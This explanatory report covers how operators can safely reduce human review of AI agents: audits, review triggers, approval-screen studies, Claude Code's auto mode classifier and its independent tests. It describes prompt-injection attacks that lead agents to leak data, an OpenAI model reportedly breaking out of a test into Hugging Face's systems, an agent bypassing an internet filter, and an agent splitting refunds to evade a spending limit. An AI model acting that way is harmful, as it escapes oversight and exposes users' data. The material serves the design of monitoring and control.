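3. Test the reviewers with planted errors.
4. Run a trial. Software picks half of the replies at random to go out without review, and a colleague with the full records checks each one afterwards. The shop sends 1,000 replies a month, so this gives 1,000 unreviewed replies in two months. If 13 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 0.8% to 2.2%, which is below the limit.
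5. Widen in stages, for example from half of the replies to 80% and then to all of them, with the same check at each stage.
6. Keep auditing a random sample for as long as the agent runs.
7. Write down before the trial starts what will bring review back.

Where the law requires a person to decide every case, the shop would stop after the third step and use the results to improve the review. The shop should also plant errors in the audit, because a colleague who misses half of the wrong replies will make the agent's error rate look half as high as it is.

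### What brings review back

Suppose the shop audits 50 replies a month and restores full review if three or more are wrong. At the current error rate of 1.3%, that would happen by chance in about 3% of months. If the error rate rose to 10%, the audit would trigger full review in 89% of months, but if it rose only to 5%, the chance would be 46%. A small audit is therefore good at detecting a collapse and slow to detect a gradual decline, so the shop needs other triggers too:

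| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Three wrong replies in a monthly audit of 50 | Review every reply until someone finds the cause |
| Staff reverse or correct twice as many actions as usual | Review half of the cases and audit the rest |
| Complaints double | Check the complaints first, then review the kinds of case they concern |
| A new model version | Repeat the planted errors and the trial |
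| A new tool or wider permissions | Treat what the agent can now do as a new action class, with full review |
| One severe incident, such as sending a customer's records to a stranger | Stop the agent, then decide |

The shop has to choose these numbers in advance, because a team that enjoys working without the queue will be tempted to explain away the third wrong reply.

Hsu and colleagues propose a similar list for every agent that a financial firm deploys. Changes that would ordinarily cancel an agent's assurance include a new use case, a more consequential class of action, the removal of an important control, and new ways for agents to delegate work to each other. They also mention a stricter option in which the assurance lapses after a set number of days unless someone reconfirms it. This would help with gradual changes that trigger no alert, such as a shift in what customers write about.

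### Redesigning the checkpoint

Keeping or removing a checkpoint are not the only choices. An operator can also change what the reviewer decides on.

An agent can interrupt reviewers less often by grouping similar actions into one larger decision. If it wants to apply the same correction to ten customer records, the reviewer could see all ten results together and approve the correction once. This saves nine interruptions, but one careless approval now affects ten customers. The approval should cover only the actions the reviewer saw, so if the agent adds an eleventh record, it has to ask again.

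Automated screening can decide which cases need a person, as with the refunds. A rule can also take account of what the agent did earlier. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that asks for approval before an agent that has read data sends anything out, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recorded runs, it would have asked about the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule, which separated only reading from writing, would have asked in 18. The 11 additional attacks were all cases where the new rule would have asked because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the new rule would have made nine more approval requests than the simpler one.

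#### Showing consequences to an automated approver

The text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The command deletes only those files in one project, but in another project with a different build script, the same command also deletes the source code.

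The Caper system first runs an agent's command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives a separate model a short report of the files that changed and the connections the command attempted. If the model rejects the command, the system restores the earlier state. Caper was tested on 102 tasks with a hidden harmful effect, each paired with a safe twin that used the same request and command. With the report, the approving model blocked 1% of the safe twins, down from 62% without it, and 8% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, down from 18%.

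Better evidence didn't make up for poor judgment, though. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, the report cut false blocks from 54% to 5%, but harm rose from 25% to 33%. Caper also can't try out a payment or an email this way, because nobody can take either back once it leaves the isolated copy.

#### Showing consequences to people

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested a similar idea on human reviewers in a November 2026 study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into the report. The agent then asks to send the report, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

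The study randomly or otherwise divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each person decided on six unsafe and six legitimate requests:

| | Short description | With exact details | With instructions and full history | History organized by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
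| All requests approved | 73.3% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| Median decision time | 16 seconds | 23 seconds | 39 seconds | 33 seconds |

The last two screens contained the same facts, but the final one added a sentence connecting them, explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether that was allowed.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing it by consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the screen organized by consequence than with the full history (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The rate of legitimate approvals was 1.7 points lower (interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher). When a violation depended on several linked steps, each screen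 led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

The approval rates that Hossain and colleagues report for unsafe and legitimate requests show that people were better at telling the two apart with the consequence screen than with the short description. Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from the pooled figures, rises from about 1.3 to 1.8. People also became readier to refuse, which could be a problem where unsafe requests are rare. If 1% of 10,000 requests were unsafe and these rates still held, people using the consequence screen would stop about 31 more unsafe requests than those using the short description, but they would also refuse about 578 more legitimate ones, or about 19 for each extra unsafe request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe request would do.

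The software that supplied the consequences could also block actions itself. In separate tests on two small models, it cut successful attacks from 110 to 13 out of 240, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software stop clear violations and having people review the cases where it lacks evidence.

### Claude Code's change of default

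In August 2026, Anthropic made automated screening, or auto mode, the default in Claude Code. Its reasons fit the second pattern in the table, because users approved nearly every prompt and Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the planted commands. Anthropic therefore presented the change as a fix for ineffective human review, and didn't claim that the agent was reliable enough to act unchecked.

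Many users had already turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Automated screening could increase oversight for these users but reduce it for someone who read every prompt carefully. The company's averages don't separate the two groups.

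Anthropic also reported results from two outside firms. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with malicious instructions in web pages or files, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on.

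The second result is weak evidence about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models provided nearly all of the protection themselves. Only 0.09% of attacks on them succeeded without screening. Repeating each scenario ten times also adds less evidence than testing ten different scenarios would. If the result is treated as 72 independent tests, the attack success rate on new scenarios could still be as high as about 4%.

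#### Which decisions still reach a person

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves tools that the user has marked "ask", and company administrators can require the same for connections to other services.

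The return to manual approval depends on the classifier detecting a problem. If it wrongly allows a command, it records no block and nobody is asked to approve the command. The user's own "ask" rules guard better against this error because they apply whether or not the classifier detects a risk.

Anthropic announced on October 22 that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, for individual and team plans. The company said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data covered only Claude Code. Apps that handle email or calendars take different actions, so a catch rate for dangerous shell commands is weak evidence of how well auto mode works in them. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions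 started by other software, and set-ups for American health data, still began in Manual mode.

#### What independent tests have found

The day after the August announcement, Willison (2026) called for more independent confirmation and described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a software package includes instructions for the agent to download files before running the package's tests, and the download tool itself steals the user's data.

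On August 27, Willison wrote about an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claimed that it worked 80% of the time. Claude Code unpacked an archive and ran a harmless-looking program, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys.

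Two academic studies also found much higher miss rates than Anthropic did:

| | Test cases | Result for auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% missed |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions that exceeded deliberately vague requests | 81% missed |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Coding tasks with a risk of harm | 14.8% of tasks ended in harm |
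| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Harm hidden inside a tool | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm |

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode four months before it became the default. Part of the 81% arose because the classifier didn't check edits to files inside the project, which made up 37% of the actions. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of those it should have allowed. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's software, but with models from two other companies as the classifier and the agent. Their figures therefore describe the design more than the product Anthropic's customers use, and they were comparing that design with their own system.

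These tests show that the 89% catch rate applies to obvious dangers, and that a user whose agent handles unfamiliar code needs isolation as well as screening. None of the tests included human reviewers, who might have missed just as many of the hidden effects, so they don't establish that Anthropic should have kept manual approval.

### OpenAI's pause after incidents

OpenAI instead reduced its agents' autonomy in 2026, in response to single incidents. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Simon Willison, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI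 then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, and without tools a model can't act as an agent. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

An approval rate would not have helped with this decision, because an agent that gets around its limits doesn't ask for permission, so its actions never enter the approval log. Reducing autonomy can also require much less evidence than expanding it. One escape shows that a barrier doesn't hold, while an operator may need hundreds of observations to show that failures are rare enough to allow more autonomy.

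### How targets spoil the measures

Once people's pay or an agent's promotion depends on a measure, they may find ways to improve the number without improving the work. Each measure therefore needs a partner that gets worse when this happens:

| Target | How to meet it without doing better | Measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher unmodified approval rate | Reviewers stop correcting proposals, or correct them after approval | Catch rate, and corrections made later |
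| Higher modification rate | Reviewers reword sound proposals | Share of changes that fix a material error |
| Higher rejection rate | Reviewers refuse harmless proposals to look independent | False block rate |
| Lower false block rate | Reviewers approve everything | Catch rate |
| Higher catch rate | Reviewers refuse everything, or learn to recognize the tests | False block rate, and catch rate on new kinds of planted error |
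| Lower escalation rate or false escalation rate | The agent keeps hard cases | Missed escalation rate |
| Lower missed escalation rate | The agent escalates nearly everything | Share of routine cases escalated |
| Shorter approval latency | Reviewers skim | Active review time and catch rate |
| Fewer approval requests | Users switch the requests off | Review coverage |

Wu and colleagues tested several guard models on tasks with hidden harm. One of them, Qwen3Guard, had a false block rate of zero because it blocked nothing, and 68% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Another, TS-Guard, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, but it also blocked 8.8% of their safe counterparts.

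Approval requests can disappear because users have stopped requiring them. By June 2026, 43% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. A manager who wanted fewer interruptions would have seen this as an improvement. Auto mode no longer applies such rules, because the commands they allow would otherwise skip the classifier as well as the user's approval.

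About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, include at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the rate could be the same if every block were a mistake, so testing that claim requires checking how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

Spending limits also need to be paired with another check. If the shop's agent can issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, it can pay a $90 refund in two parts, and every entry in the log will be within the limit. Adding up the refunds for each order would expose this. A manager whose bonus depends on the results should not run that check or choose the planted errors and audit samples.
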